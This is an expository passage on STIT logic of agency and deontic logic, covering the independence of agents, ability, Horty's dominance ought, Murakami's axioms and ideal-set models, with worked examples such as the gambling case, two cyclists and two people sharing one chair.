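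Suppose a robber can threaten a cashier or leave, and the cashier can hand over the money or keep it. If there is a world where the robber makes the threat and the cashier keeps the money, the robber does not see to it that the cashier hands it over. The modeller might leave that world out, thinking that no cashier would resist. But then "threaten" and "keep the money" have no world in common, which violates independence. To restore independence without adding the world, the modeller can merge the cashier's two cells into one. The robber then sees to it that the money changes hands, but the cashier does not, because the cashier has no choice.

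Herzig and colleagues accept that the theorem may look unfortunate from a common-sense point of view, but point out that it fits game theory and social choice theory. When players move simultaneously, no player's move can respond to another's. This is a good defence of the theorem as a claim about simultaneous choice. But a soldier obeys an order after hearing it, so an account of commanding needs at least two moments, as in Lorini and Sartor's work on influence. It would be a mistake to read [1][2]φ as "agent 1 makes agent 2 see to it that φ" and conclude that nobody ever makes anybody do anything.

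Logics of "bringing it about", a separate family that goes back to Kanger and Ingmar Pörn, do not assume independence, and they allow one agent to bring it about that another brings about φ, even when φ could have been false. Herzig and colleagues describe a dispute about whether the first agent then brings about φ too. A common-law maxim holds that whoever acts through another acts personally, but Dag Elgesem and others disagree. Felipe Santos and colleagues use separate operators for direct and indirect agency, and on their account an agent who directly gets someone else to bring about φ does not directly bring about φ. In STIT logic the maxim is trivially true, because φ is settled whenever [1][2]φ holds, and every agent sees to whatever is settled.

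### What an agent can do

The formula ◇[i]φ, which appears in the independence axiom, is the usual STIT definition of ability. Agent i can see to it that φ if φ holds throughout at least one of i's cells. Since whatever is true is possible, [i]φ implies ◇[i]φ, so an agent who sees to it that φ is able to do so.

This is a demanding kind of ability. Anthony Kenny counted people as able to do something if they usually succeed when they try under normal conditions, as an expert darts player does when aiming at the bullseye. But experts sometimes miss, and if every choice leaves a miss possible, ◇[i]φ is false for the expert and the novice alike. A novice's lucky hit is no counterexample to "agents can do whatever they do", because the novice's choice didn't guarantee the hit. The definition also requires an opportunity. Under Elgesem's notion of ability, a lion in a zoo can catch a zebra, but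 ◇[i]φ is false of the lion if none of its present choices guarantees a catch.

The definition is too broad in one respect. Every agent sees to whatever is settled, so every agent counts as able to see to it. Adding the condition ◇¬φ excludes these cases.

An agent's abilities do not always combine or divide. Jade can keep left and can keep right, but she cannot do both. She can also see to the tautology "there is a collision or there is not", but she cannot see to either disjunct, because the outcome also depends on Kai's choice.

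With independence, if one agent can guarantee a result, no other agent can guarantee its opposite. ◇[1]φ and ◇[2]¬φ can never both be true, because the agents could then make φ both true and false. This is hard to accept when two people want the same thing and either of them could take it.

### Two people and one chair

Li and Ju (2024), in *A minimal coalition logic*, describe two agents in a room with a single chair. Either can sit, but they cannot both sit at once. Call them Ann and Ben, and let their choices be to sit or to stand:

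| | Ann sits | Ann stands |
|---|---|---|
| **Ben sits** | no world | w2 |
| **Ben stands** | w1 | w3 |

Ann can see to it that Ann sits, and Ben can see to it that Ben sits, but there is no world where both sit. The independence axiom is therefore false here, and so is the theorem that depends on it. At w1, Ann's cell contains only w1, while Ben's cell is {w1, w3}, and Ben stands at both worlds. So by taking the chair, Ann prevents Ben from choosing to sit and sees to it that Ben sees to it that Ben stands, although this was not settled, because Ben sits at w2.

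The usual reply, which came up earlier with the narrow doorway, is to let the cells stand for attempts. If both try to sit, chance decides who gets the chair:

| | Ann tries to sit | Ann does not try |
|---|---|---|
| **Ben tries to sit** | w4: Ann sits; w5: Ben sits | w2: Ben sits |
| **Ben does not try** | w1: Ann sits | w3: nobody sits |

Every combination of choices now has a world. But Ann can no longer see to it that she sits, because the cell for trying contains w5, where Ben gets the chair. Ben likewise can no longer see to it that he sits. Whether these losses are acceptable depends on whether we think Ann was ever able to guarantee herself the chair while Ben was also free to try for it.

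Li and Ju reject the reply. They argue that because people can always try things at the same time, every combination of actions would be available and availability would become trivial, even though it makes sense to say that Ann and Ben cannot sit at the same time. The STIT model of attempts can still express that fact, as ¬◇(Ann sits ∧ Ben sits), but it no longer treats it as a limit on which choices can be combined. Li and Ju also object that the outcome of two attempts may not be determined. This is a problem for standard coalition logic, a logic of what groups can guarantee, because it assigns exactly one outcome to each combination of everyone's actions. STIT logic avoids the problem because it allows a combination of choices to leave several worlds open.

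Li and Ju's own logic drops the independence axiom. It requires only that each available action of one group be compatible with some action of the others. They illustrate the difference with two people trapped in a laboratory with a leaking container of toxic gas. With two gas masks, both people can put one on, and independence holds. With only one mask, either person can take it but not both, so independence fails.

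Outside coalition logic, Marek Sergot also argued against independence in the STIT tradition, and Royakkers and Hughes did so in dynamic logic, according to *Seven kinds of equivalent models for generalized coalition logics* (2025). But *Completeness of coalition logics with seriality, independence of agents, or determinism* (2024) points out that the assumption is reasonable where actions do not interfere, as in rock-paper-scissors, and credits Sergot with observing that it holds for attempts. In *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames*, Chen, Ju and Ågotnes (2026) study the eight classes of models that result from keeping or dropping independence and two other assumptions.

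### Refraining

As before, an agent refrains from seeing to φ by seeing to it that she does not see to φ. This definition needs the deliberative stit, because [i]ᵈ¬[i]ᵈφ requires that the agent could have seen to φ. With the Chellas stit, an agent would refrain from everything she does not do.

Refraining from refraining is the same as doing. In the door example, i refrains by leaving the door alone, and the only way to refrain from that is to close it. For the deliberative stit in general, an agent who refrains from refraining could have refrained, and so was able to see to φ. Anyone able to see to φ either does so or refrains. Since this agent does not refrain, the agent sees to φ.

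Herzig and colleagues note that the equivalence holds for the Chellas and deliberative operators without further assumptions. For the achievement stit, which concerns an earlier choice, it holds only if agents do not make infinitely many real choices in a finite time.

### Limiting the number of choices

Agents who make infinitely many choices in a finite period are called "busy choosers". Lyon and van Berkel report that Belnap, Perloff and Xu considered limiting agents' choices because of busy choosers. The resulting condition, which is optional, allows each agent at most k choice cells at a moment. Equivalently, among any k + 1 worlds, at least two must lie in the same cell of the agent. By convention, k = 0 means no limit.

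Lyon (2021), in *Refining Labelled Systems for Modal and Constructive Logics with Applications*, gives an axiom for each k. For k = 1 it is ◇[i]φ → φ. An agent with a single cell can see to something only if it is true at every world, so it is true whatever happens. For k = 2 the axiom is:

(◇[i]φ₁ ∧ ◇(¬φ₁ ∧ [i]φ₂)) → (φ₁ ∨ φ₂)

The formula ◇[i]φ₁ requires a cell where φ₁ holds throughout. The formula ◇(¬φ₁ ∧ [i]φ₂) requires a cell where φ₂ holds throughout but φ₁ fails somewhere, so this cell differs from the first. If the agent has only two cells, these cover the whole moment, and φ₁ or φ₂ is true at every world. If Jade could also stop, the axiom would fail. If φ₁ is "Jade keeps left" and φ₂ is "Jade keeps right", neither is true at the worlds where Jade stops.

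Ruling out busy choosers is a weak reason to impose this limit in a single-moment model. An agent is a busy chooser because of the number of occasions on which they choose, whereas k restricts the number of options on one occasion. So it still allows a busy chooser who has two options at each of infinitely many moments, and it excludes an agent who chooses only once, from infinitely many options. The limit is more useful for describing a particular situation, such as a road with two lanes and no room to stop.

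## Why is what an agent ought to do different from what ought to be?

The logic so far covers what agents see to and can see to, but not their duties. The older way to add duties is to put an impersonal operator O, "it ought to be that", in front of [i]φ. "Ann ought to see to it that the door is shut" becomes "it ought to be that Ann sees to it that the door is shut". Philosophers call this the Meinong–Chisholm analysis, after Alexius Meinong and Roderick Chisholm.

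Horty (2001), in *Agency and deontic logic*, made the analysis precise in order to refute it. Each history has a number that measures how good it is, and the number stays the same from one moment to the next. In a single-moment model, each world w therefore has one value, val(w). If some worlds are best, the clause for O is:

w ⊨ Oφ if and only if φ is true at every world in W with the highest value.

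O obeys all the laws of standard deontic logic, and the clause also makes Oφ → ◇φ and □φ → Oφ valid. Paul McNamara objects to this in a review of the book, also titled *Agency and Deontic Logic*, on the grounds that it is settled that some children will die of starvation, yet this ought not to be so. The clause implies that they ought to, because it compares only worlds that are still possible. This restriction makes sense if O is meant to guide a choice at the present moment, but it does not fit the way people talk about ideals.

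### What the older analysis gets right

In *Ought, Agents, and Actions*, Schroeder (2010) distinguishes an evaluative "ought", about what would happen if things were ideal, from a deliberative "ought", about what to do. His example is Luckless Larry, who has lost his family, his job and his health. If there is any justice, Larry ought to win the lottery. But "win the lottery" doesn't answer Larry if he asks for advice, and nobody can hold him accountable for not winning.

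The older analysis handles this case. O(Larry wins) may be true, but O[Larry](Larry wins) is false, because no choice of Larry's guarantees a win.

Horty also answers an objection from Peter Geach, which resembles the earlier example of Ben's visit to Ann. Fred dances with Ginger exactly when Ginger dances with Fred, so the analysis seems to imply that Fred has a duty to dance with Ginger only if she has a duty to dance with him. Horty replies that the objection overlooks who sees to it that they dance. If p is "Fred and Ginger dance together", then [Fred]p and [Ginger]p are different formulas, and one can be true at the best worlds while the other is false.

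McNamara accepts the distinction but doubts the example, because dancing requires both partners. If Ginger can refuse, Fred has no choice that guarantees p, so O[Fred]p is false no matter how the worlds are ranked. In Horty's model, however, neither dancer can see to it that he or she does not dance.

Larry's case raises a more serious difficulty. He can win only if he has a ticket. If he can buy one now, he does so at every best world, so O[Larry](Larry buys a ticket) is true, however long the odds and however badly he needs the money.

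### The gambling case

Horty's main argument against the older analysis is a simpler version of this difficulty. Agent i has 5 dollars and can either bet them on a coin toss or keep them. Winning the bet leaves i with 10 dollars, and losing it leaves i with nothing. Suppose money is all that matters and the coin lands by chance.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **i gambles** | w1: 10 | w2: 0 |
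| **i keeps the money** | w3: 5 | w4: 5 |

Let g be "i gambles". At the best world, w1, agent i's cell is {w1, w2}. Since g is true at both worlds, [i]g is true at w1, and so O[i]g is true at every world. On the older analysis, this means that i ought to gamble. But i cannot choose w1 itself. By gambling, i can only ensure that the outcome is w1 or w2, and w2 is the worst world.

The size of the possible loss makes no difference. In a version from the seminar notes *Session 10* (2019), the gambler can end up at −20, and the best world still contains gambling. Bartha (2002), in another review titled *Agency and Deontic Logic*, finds it doubly strange that the probabilities make no difference either.

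Bartha also points out that Horty's example assigns the same values to everybody, as utilitarianism requires, even though the gambler's gain is the bookmaker's loss. If both people count equally, all four worlds are equally good and there is no longer a duty to gamble. Bartha therefore replaces the bet with a decision whether to allow research that might bring everyone cheap energy or a nuclear disaster. Banning the research corresponds to keeping the 5 dollars.

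McNamara raises a deeper objection to the argument, which assumes that whatever is necessary for something that ought to be also ought to be. It ought to be that i wins, and i cannot win without gambling, so it ought to be that i gambles. Many philosophers reject this assumption because it leads to paradoxes. If they are right, one can keep the older analysis of duty and deny that it ought to be that i gambles.

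This saves the older analysis only by giving up the clause for O, since any rule of the form "true at all the best worlds" makes the principle valid. The gambling case therefore shows that the analysis and that clause cannot both be right, but the analysis might still work with a different account of O.

### Ranking choices instead of worlds

In the 1996 article, Horty proposed an operator based on how decision theorists treat choice under uncertainty, where a person knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. We write ⊙[i]φ for "i ought to see to it that φ", where ⊙[i] is a single operator that includes the agent. In the language of Murakami's *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel* (2007), ⊙φ without an agent is not a formula, because a duty must belong to someone.

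The definition has four steps.

1. **States.** A state for agent i is an intersection of choice cells, one for each of the other agents. It represents the circumstances that the others create for i. If there are no other agents, the only state is W.
2. **Comparing sets of worlds.** X ≤ Y means that val(x) ≤ val(y) for every x in X and every y in Y. Even the worst world in Y is then at least as good as the best in X.
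3. **Comparing choices.** A choice K′ weakly dominates a choice K if K ∩ S ≤ K′ ∩ S for every state S. K′ strongly dominates K if K′ weakly dominates K and K does not weakly dominate K′.
4. **Optimal choices.** A choice is optimal if no other choice available to the agent strongly dominates it.

K′ strongly dominates K if K′ is never worse and, in at least one state, a world in K′ is better than a world in K. Game theorists usually call this weak dominance. The third step relies on independence of agents to ensure that K ∩ S is never empty, since any comparison with an empty set would be trivially true.

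If agent i has finitely many choices, the dominance ought is:

w ⊨ ⊙[i]φ if and only if φ is true at every world in every optimal choice of i.

The right-hand side does not mention w, so i has the same duties at every world of the moment.

In the gambling case there is only one agent, so the only state is W. Gambling leads to a value of 10 or 0, and keeping the money leads to a value of 5. Since 10 > 5 and 0 < 5, neither choice weakly dominates the other, and both are optimal. So ⊙[i]g and ⊙[i]¬g are both false, and agent i may gamble or not. The result is the same if a second agent decides which side of the coin faces up, because gambling is better if that agent chooses heads and worse if they choose tails.

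### Two tables with two agents

*Session 10* has an example that shows why the comparison goes state by state. A student can study or slack while an administrator chooses a strict or a lenient examiner. With some illustrative values, the table is:

| | Strict examiner | Lenient examiner |
|---|---|---|
| **Student studies** | 6 | 9 |
| **Student slacks** | 2 | 7 |

Slacking with a lenient examiner (7) is better than studying with a strict one (6), so studying isn't better if we compare the two rows as wholes. But the student can't influence who the examiner is, so we compare the actions separately for each examiner. Studying is better than slacking with a strict examiner (6 against 2) and with a lenient one (9 against 7). Studying therefore strongly dominates slacking, and the student ought to study.

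In another exercise from *Session 10*, Rick and Morty are going to a party and each decides what to bring:

| | Morty: wine | Morty: beer | Morty: nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rick: wine** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Rick: snacks** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Rick: nothing** | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For Rick, bringing wine is as good as bringing snacks if Morty brings something, and better if Morty doesn't. Wine is also never worse than bringing nothing, and is better in two of the three states. Wine is therefore Rick's only optimal choice, so Rick ought to bring wine. But "it ought to be that Rick brings wine" is false, because the value is also highest when Rick brings snacks and Morty brings beer.

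Neither kind of "ought" therefore implies the other. In the gambling case, it ought to be that i gambles, but i has no duty to. At the party, Rick has a duty to bring wine, but it is false that it ought to be that he brings it. The older analysis allows only the first combination, because on that analysis an agent's duty (O[i]φ) always implies that φ ought to be (Oφ).

What an agent ought to do can differ from what ought to be, but the two cannot contradict each other when the agent has finitely many choices and some world is best. Suppose a best world lies in a choice K. If K is not optimal, some optimal choice strongly dominates it. In the state that contains the best world, every world in the optimal choice is at least as good as that one, so it is also best. Some optimal choice therefore contains a best world. If ⊙[i]φ is true, φ holds throughout every optimal choice, so φ is true at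 that best world and O¬φ is false.

The same values can give different agents different duties. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (2019) attributes this to the fact that what an agent ought to do depends on how the agent's own choices group worlds into choice cells.

### When no choice is optimal

With infinitely many choices, there may be no optimal choice. In an example from Murakami, a single agent picks a natural number n and the outcome has value n, so a larger number is always better. The simple clause would then make every formula obligatory, even a contradiction, because "every optimal choice guarantees φ" is trivially true when there are no optimal choices.

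Horty's general definition avoids this. ⊙[i]φ is true if and only if, for every choice K that does not guarantee φ, the agent has a choice K′ such that:

- K′ strongly dominates K;
- K′ guarantees φ; and
- every choice that weakly dominates K′ also guarantees φ.

The agent ought to pick a number greater than 2. For the choices 0, 1 and 2, let K′ be 3, which is better than all of them. Every choice at least as good as 3 is also greater than 2. But the agent has no duty to pick an even number. For every odd number there is a larger even number, which satisfies the first two conditions, but there is also an odd number larger than that even number, so the third condition fails. Without the third condition, the agent would have a duty to pick an even number and, by the same reasoning, a duty to pick an odd one.

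When the agent has finitely many choices, the general definition agrees with the simple one. If an optimal choice fails to guarantee φ, no choice strongly dominates it, so ⊙[i]φ is false on both definitions. Suppose instead that all optimal choices guarantee φ. Then for each K that fails to guarantee φ, some optimal choice K′ strongly dominates K. Any choice that weakly dominates K′ is also optimal, since otherwise some choice would strongly dominate K′. It therefore guarantees φ, so ⊙[i]φ is true on both definitions.

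### Sure-thing reasoning

Decision theorists call the argument for studying sure-thing reasoning. List the possible circumstances, find that one choice is better in each, and conclude that it is better overall. *Session 10* takes an example from Horty to show how this can go wrong. Suppose that the student divides the possibilities into passing and failing:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Student studies** | 4 | 0 |
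| **Student slacks** | 6 | 2 |

Slacking is better by 2 whether the student passes or fails, but this does not show that the student should slack, because passing depends partly on studying. Suppose the probability of passing is 0.8 with study and 0.1 without. The expected value of studying is then 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2, and the expected value of slacking is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.4.

The mistaken reasoning still satisfies the formal condition of independence, because all four combinations are possible. Some students study and fail, while others slack and pass. Sure-thing reasoning also requires the circumstances to be causally independent of the choice, meaning that they would have been the same if the agent had chosen differently. Horty's definition uses only the simultaneous choices of other agents as states, and what i does cannot affect those choices.

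Passing and failing are not choices another agent makes when the student decides whether to study, so they are not states, and the only state is W. Studying has the values 4 and 0, slacking has 6 and 2, and neither dominates the other. The student therefore has no obligation to slack under the dominance ought. The student would have one if a modeller added an examiner who passes or fails the student at that same moment. Adding the examiner would be a modelling error unless the examiner really decides without seeing the student's work.

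Newcomb's problem shows the difference between causal and statistical independence. In the version in *Session 10*, a being that predicts people's choices with 90 per cent accuracy offers you two boxes. One is open and contains €1,000. The other is closed and contains €1,000,000 if the being predicted you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Taking both gives you €1,000 more than taking only the closed box, whatever the closed box contains. But given the predictor's accuracy, the expected value of taking only the closed box is €900,000, and that of taking both is €101,000.

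The prediction was made before you choose, so the contents of the closed box are already settled. Every world at that moment either has the money in the box or lacks it. In either case, taking both boxes strongly dominates taking one, so the dominance ought requires you to take both. People who think taking one box is the rational choice will see this as an objection to dominance reasoning, even where the causal condition holds.

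Chance causes a different problem. Suppose ticket A pays 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, while ticket B pays 11 for heads and 1 for tails. B is better either way. If a second agent sets the coin, there are two states and i ought to take B. If chance decides, the only state is W. B then does not dominate A, because B's worst value (1) is less than A's best (10), so i has no duty to take B. A modeller can fix this by treating the coin as an extra agent with two cells, provided the toss happens whichever ticket i takes.

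McNamara notices a related oddity in how Horty compares sets of worlds. A set with the values 10 and 0 is not as good as itself, because 10 is greater than 0. McNamara doubts that an uncertain future should have this effect. The oddity doesn't change anyone's duties, because a choice can't strongly dominate itself anyway.

### Too few duties?

McNamara's main criticism is that dominance gives people too few duties. Suppose that you have to keep an appointment and can get there only by driving. At any junction another driver could run a red light and kill you. Some illustrative values are:

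| | Others obey the lights | Someone runs a light |
|---|---|---|
| **You drive** | 10 | −100 |
| **You stay at home** | 0 | 0 |

Driving does not dominate staying at home, so you have no duty to keep the appointment. Because other people can ruin most plans in a similar way, many ordinary duties would disappear.

One reply is to use probabilities. Horty avoids them because he thinks they are often unavailable or meaningless, especially for other agents' choices. McNamara partly agrees, since drivers don't know the numerical probability of an accident at each junction. But drivers still conclude that they should go, so they can't be relying on expected value, or on dominance alone. McNamara grants that Horty may be right about what is reasonable for someone who has only the information in these models, and regards explaining how drivers reach their conclusion as an unsolved problem for decision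 theory in general.

Sun and Baniasadi, in *STIT based deontic logics for the miners puzzle*, instead rank choices pessimistically, by their worst outcomes. In the usual version of the puzzle, ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and a flood is coming. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. If we treat the miners' location as a state, no choice dominates another, although blocking neither seems wisest to someone who doesn't know where they are. The pessimistic ranking favours blocking neither, because the worst outcome is then nine survivors instead of none.

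Under the pessimistic ranking, the gambler also ought to keep the 5 dollars. But the driver ought to stay at home, since the worst outcome there is 0 and the worst on the road is −100. This is the wrong duty for the driver, who had none under dominance. Other logics take account of what agents know. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (2019) does this for Horty's puzzles about betting on coins. A 2021 logic takes account of beliefs and expected utility, and is named after them.

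Horty's second definition, which he calls "orthodox" act utilitarianism, yields more duties. It judges a choice by the state the other agents actually bring about. If the other drivers obey the lights, you ought to drive, and if one runs a light, you ought to stay at home. McNamara thinks the difference between this definition and dominance may explain why people waver about cases where the right act depends on what others do. But the orthodox definition is less useful for advice, because at the moment of choice nobody can tell you which state you are in.

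### Murakami's axioms

Murakami's *Utilitarian Deontic Logic* (2004) gives a complete list of axioms for the dominance ought in single-moment models with a value for each world. The axioms include those of basic STIT, the laws of a normal operator for ⊙[i], axioms that connect the operators, and one for identity between agents.

The connections between the operators follow from Horty's definition. Three valid ones are:

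- □φ → ⊙[i]φ. Whatever is settled is true throughout every choice, so the agent ought to see to it.
- ⊙[i]φ → ◇[i]φ. If φ is obligatory, at least one available choice guarantees it.
- ⊙[i]φ → □⊙[i]φ. A duty is the same at every world of the moment.

Murakami proved that every formula consistent with the axioms is true somewhere in a finite model whose only values are 0 and 1. The logic is therefore decidable, meaning a mechanical procedure can determine whether any given formula is valid. The procedure searches for a proof of the formula and for a finite counterexample at the same time, and one search must succeed.

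Two values are enough, and a short argument shows why when the model is finite. Give the value 1 to each world where every agent makes an optimal choice, and 0 to the rest. Take any optimal choice of agent i and any non-optimal one. If all the other agents choose optimally, the optimal choice gives only 1s and the non-optimal one only 0s. In all other states both give only 0s. So the optimal choice strongly dominates the non-optimal one, and no optimal choice strongly dominates another. Each agent therefore has the same optimal choices as before, and every formula keeps its truth value. The argument needs independence, which guarantees that i's choices are compatible with optimal choices by everyone else.

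In the gambling case both choices are optimal, so all four worlds get the value 1. A language that has ⊙ but not O therefore cannot distinguish the gambler's situation from one where all outcomes are equally good. It also follows that finite models could omit values and mark each agent's best choices, which is the idea behind logics that use ideal sets.

Bartha objects to shared values and would let each agent or group rank the outcomes differently, so that a model could represent conflicts between individual interests and the common good. Murakami reports that the axioms stay the same when each agent has separate values, so Bartha's change would let modellers describe more situations without changing which formulas of this language are valid.

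The dominance ought, ⊙[i], is a normal operator, so a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it, just as in standard deontic logic. Murakami concluded that Horty's proposal, in this simplified form, makes no essential difference to the old paradoxes, and recommended looking for operators of agency under which bringing about a result does not imply bringing about everything the result implies.

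## How is obligation defined in a single-moment model?

In a finite model with values, the dominance ought depends only on which of an agent's choices are optimal. Lyon and van Berkel therefore leave the values out and mark the best worlds directly. Their models have the worlds, choice cells and valuation of any single-moment model, plus a set I_i for each agent i. This is i's ideal set, the worlds that are best from the standpoint of i's duties. It must meet three conditions:

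- I_i is a subset of W, so every ideal world can still come about.
- I_i is not empty.
- If a world belongs to I_i, so does every other world in the same choice cell of i. I_i therefore consists of whole cells.

We write ⊗_iφ for "i ought to see to it that φ" and ⊖_iφ for its dual, ¬⊗_i¬φ. The clauses are:

- w ⊨ ⊗_iφ if and only if v ⊨ φ for every world v in I_i.
- w ⊨ ⊖_iφ if and only if v ⊨ φ for some world v in I_i.

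Standard deontic logic also treats obligation as truth at all the acceptable worlds. In the single-moment model, however, each agent has a separate set of acceptable worlds, which must respect that agent's choices.

The third condition matters most. Van Berkel (2023), in *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning*, describes two friends, John and Paul, who have quarrelled. Each can try to make up or not, and they succeed only if both try. John's choice to try is a cell with two worlds, one where Paul also tries and they make up, and one where only John tries. Because the first world is ideal for John, the third condition puts the second in his ideal set too. John then has a duty to try, but no duty to bring about a reconciliation, which he can't do alone.

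The condition also rules out the bad advice in the gambling case. The winning world alone can't be an ideal set, because the losing world lies in the same cell. Van Berkel and Lyon explain that the third condition changes the meaning of ⊗_iφ from "φ ought to be the case for agent i" to "i ought to see to it that φ".

The dual ⊖_iφ requires φ at only one of i's ideal worlds, so it can be true even when i has no choice that guarantees φ. This makes it weaker than a permission for i to see to it that φ, which is how Lyon and van Berkel read it. In the quarrel, "John and Paul do not make up" is true at one of John's ideal worlds, so putting ⊖_John in front of it gives a true formula. This means only that John has no duty to ensure that they make up. The formula ⊖_i[i]φ expresses the stronger permission, since it requires an ideal cell where φ holds throughout.

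### Why the axioms hold

*A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* adds five axioms for ⊗_i to those of basic STIT. Each follows from the clause for ⊗_i and the conditions on ideal sets.

- **⊗_i(φ → ψ) → (⊗_iφ → ⊗_iψ).** If φ → ψ and φ are both true throughout I_i, then so is ψ.
- **□φ → ⊗_iφ.** If φ is true throughout W, it is true throughout I_i, which is part of W. Since □φ is a theorem whenever φ is, so is ⊗_iφ. Together with the first axiom, this makes ⊗_i a normal operator.
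- **⊗_iφ → ◇[i]φ.** I_i is not empty, so take a world v in it. The whole of i's cell at v lies in I_i. If φ is true throughout I_i, it is true throughout this cell, so [i]φ is true at v.
- **◇⊗_iφ → □⊗_iφ.** The right-hand side of the clause for ⊗_iφ doesn't mention w, so ⊗_iφ is true at every world of the moment or at none. Duties are therefore settled.
- **□([i]φ → [i]ψ) → (⊗_iφ → ⊗_iψ).** Suppose that every choice that guarantees φ also guarantees ψ, and that φ is true throughout I_i. Any world v in I_i lies in a cell that is inside I_i, so [i]φ is true at v. Then [i]ψ is true at v, and so is ψ.

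The last of these, the monotonicity axiom, is stronger than normality, as the door example shows. Let p be "the door will be shut a minute from now" and q be "i closes the door". The conditional p → q is not settled, because the wind may shut the door instead. But i's only way to guarantee p is to close the door, so [i]p → [i]q is settled. By the axiom, a duty to see to it that the door will be shut implies a duty to close it.

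The axioms also imply that a duty to see to φ is the same as a duty to see to it that one sees to φ:

⊗_iφ ↔ ⊗_i[i]φ

From left to right, the derivation is:

1. By S5, [i]φ → [i][i]φ is a theorem.
2. So □([i]φ → [i][i]φ) is also a theorem.
3. The monotonicity axiom, with [i]φ in place of ψ, yields ⊗_iφ → ⊗_i[i]φ.

From right to left:

1. By S5, [i]φ → φ is a theorem.
2. So ⊗_i([i]φ → φ) is also a theorem.
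3. The first axiom yields ⊗_i[i]φ → ⊗_iφ.

Van Berkel shows that ⊗_iφ → ⊗_i[i]φ can replace the monotonicity axiom. Assume □([i]φ → [i]ψ) and ⊗_iφ. The first assumption implies ⊗_i([i]φ → [i]ψ), and the second implies ⊗_i[i]φ by the new axiom. Normality then gives ⊗_i[i]ψ, and hence ⊗_iψ.

Lyon uses this shorter axiom and also replaces ⊗_iφ → ◇[i]φ with ⊗_iφ → ⊖_iφ, so each condition on ideal sets has its own axiom. The axiom □φ → ⊗_iφ corresponds to the condition that I_i is part of W, ⊗_iφ → ⊖_iφ to the condition that it is not empty, and ⊗_iφ → ⊗_i[i]φ to the condition that it consists of whole cells. The last axiom can fail if I_i contains only part of a cell. Suppose I_i contains a world v but not another world u in the same cell, and let p be true at exactly the worlds in I_i. Then ⊗_ip is true. But p is false at u, so [i]p is false at v, and ⊗_i[i]p is false since v is in I_i.

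We can still derive the replaced axiom. From ⊗_iφ we get ⊗_i[i]φ and then ⊖_i[i]φ. Whatever is true at an ideal world is possible, so ◇[i]φ follows.

Lyon also proved that every valid formula is derivable from these axioms. The proof constructs a model whose worlds are sets of formulas, each as large as it can be while staying consistent. The model can't include every such set, because □ quantifies over all its worlds. Lyon therefore fixes one set X and keeps only the sets that contain φ whenever X contains □φ. A world is ideal for i if it contains φ whenever some world contains ⊗_iφ.

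The axioms ensure that these ideal sets meet the three conditions. To verify the third, suppose v is ideal for i and u lies in the same cell as v. If some world contains ⊗_iφ, it also contains ⊗_i[i]φ. So v contains [i]φ, and therefore u contains φ. This holds for every such φ, so u is ideal too.

Because □φ implies ⊗_iφ, every agent has a duty to see to every tautology. As with the deliberative stit, an added condition can exclude such cases. Van Berkel and Lyon define a deliberative obligation as ⊗_iφ ∧ ◇¬φ, which requires that φ could turn out false. If I_i is the whole of W, then ⊗_iφ is equivalent to □φ and i has no deliberative obligations. The gambler is in this position under dominance, since both choices are optimal.

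### What the law requires of two cyclists

Lyon and van Berkel apply the definitions to the two cyclists, Jade and Kai. British traffic law requires cyclists to keep left, so each cyclist's ideal set is the cell for keeping left, which is {w1, w3} for Jade and {w1, w2} for Kai.

| World | Jade keeps | Kai keeps | Collision | Ideal for Jade | Ideal for Kai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | left | left | no | yes | yes |
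| w2 | right | left | yes | no | yes |
| w3 | left | right | yes | yes | no |
| w4 | right | right | no | no | no |

Let l be "Jade keeps left" and c be "Jade and Kai collide". Since l is true at w1 and w3, ⊗_Jade l is true at all four worlds. This obligation is also deliberative, because l is false at w2 and w4. But ⊗_Jade ¬c is false, because they collide at w3. Jade ought to keep left, but she has no duty to see to it that there is no collision, which she can't guarantee. The same is true of Kai.

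Jade violates her duty at w2 and w4, where ⊗_Jade l ∧ [Jade]¬l is true. She has the same duty there as at w1 and w3, but she sees to it that she does not fulfil it. At w4 both cyclists break the law and nobody gets hurt. At w3 Jade keeps the law but still has an accident, because Kai is on the wrong side. A world can therefore be ideal for an agent, as w3 is for Jade, even if it turns out badly.

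The obvious values are 1 for a safe outcome and 0 for a collision. Jade then does better to keep left if Kai keeps left, and to keep right if Kai keeps right. Neither choice dominates the other, so under the dominance ought Jade may do either. These values therefore don't give her the duty to keep left, which exists because the law has picked one of two equally safe conventions.

By contrast, the values of the outcomes are enough to produce John's duty to try to make up. If making up has value 1 and every other outcome has value 0, then trying is better for John when Paul tries and no worse when Paul doesn't.

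### From values to ideal sets and back

Models with values and models with ideal sets have the same valid formulas if we write ⊗_i for the dominance ought in both. Van Berkel and Lyon proved this for a language with tense in *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic*, and van Berkel later extended the result to the tenseless language of a single moment. We can convert each kind of model into the other, as we can with trees and single-moment models.

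In a model with values and finitely many choices for each agent, let I_i be the union of i's optimal choices. This set is a subset of W and consists of whole cells. It is nonempty because strong dominance is transitive and no choice strongly dominates itself, so at least one of i's finitely many choices is not strongly dominated by any other. In such a model, i ought to see to φ when φ is true throughout every optimal choice. This is the same as φ being true throughout I_i, so every formula keeps its truth value when obligation is evaluated using I_i instead.

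*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) explains the dominance ought similarly, although its models have values. An agent ought to see to something when that thing is a necessary condition of all the histories considered ideal at that moment.

In the other direction, we start with ideal sets and have to find values. A simple way is to count. Let the value of a world be the number of agents for whom it is ideal. For the cyclists, the values are:

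| | Jade keeps left | Jade keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Kai keeps left** | w1: 2 | w2: 1 |
| **Kai keeps right** | w3: 1 | w4: 0 |

Whatever Kai does, the outcome is worth one point more if Jade keeps left than if she keeps right. Keeping left is therefore her only optimal choice, so the union of her optimal choices is {w1, w3}, which is her original ideal set. Kai's case is similar.

This works for any finite number of agents. A state S for agent i is an intersection of cells, one for each of the other agents, so all the worlds in S lie in the same cell of each other agent j. Since I_j consists of whole cells of j, either all these worlds are ideal for j or none is. If the worlds in S are ideal for s of the other agents, then within S the worlds in i's ideal cells have value s + 1 and the worlds in i's other cells have value s.

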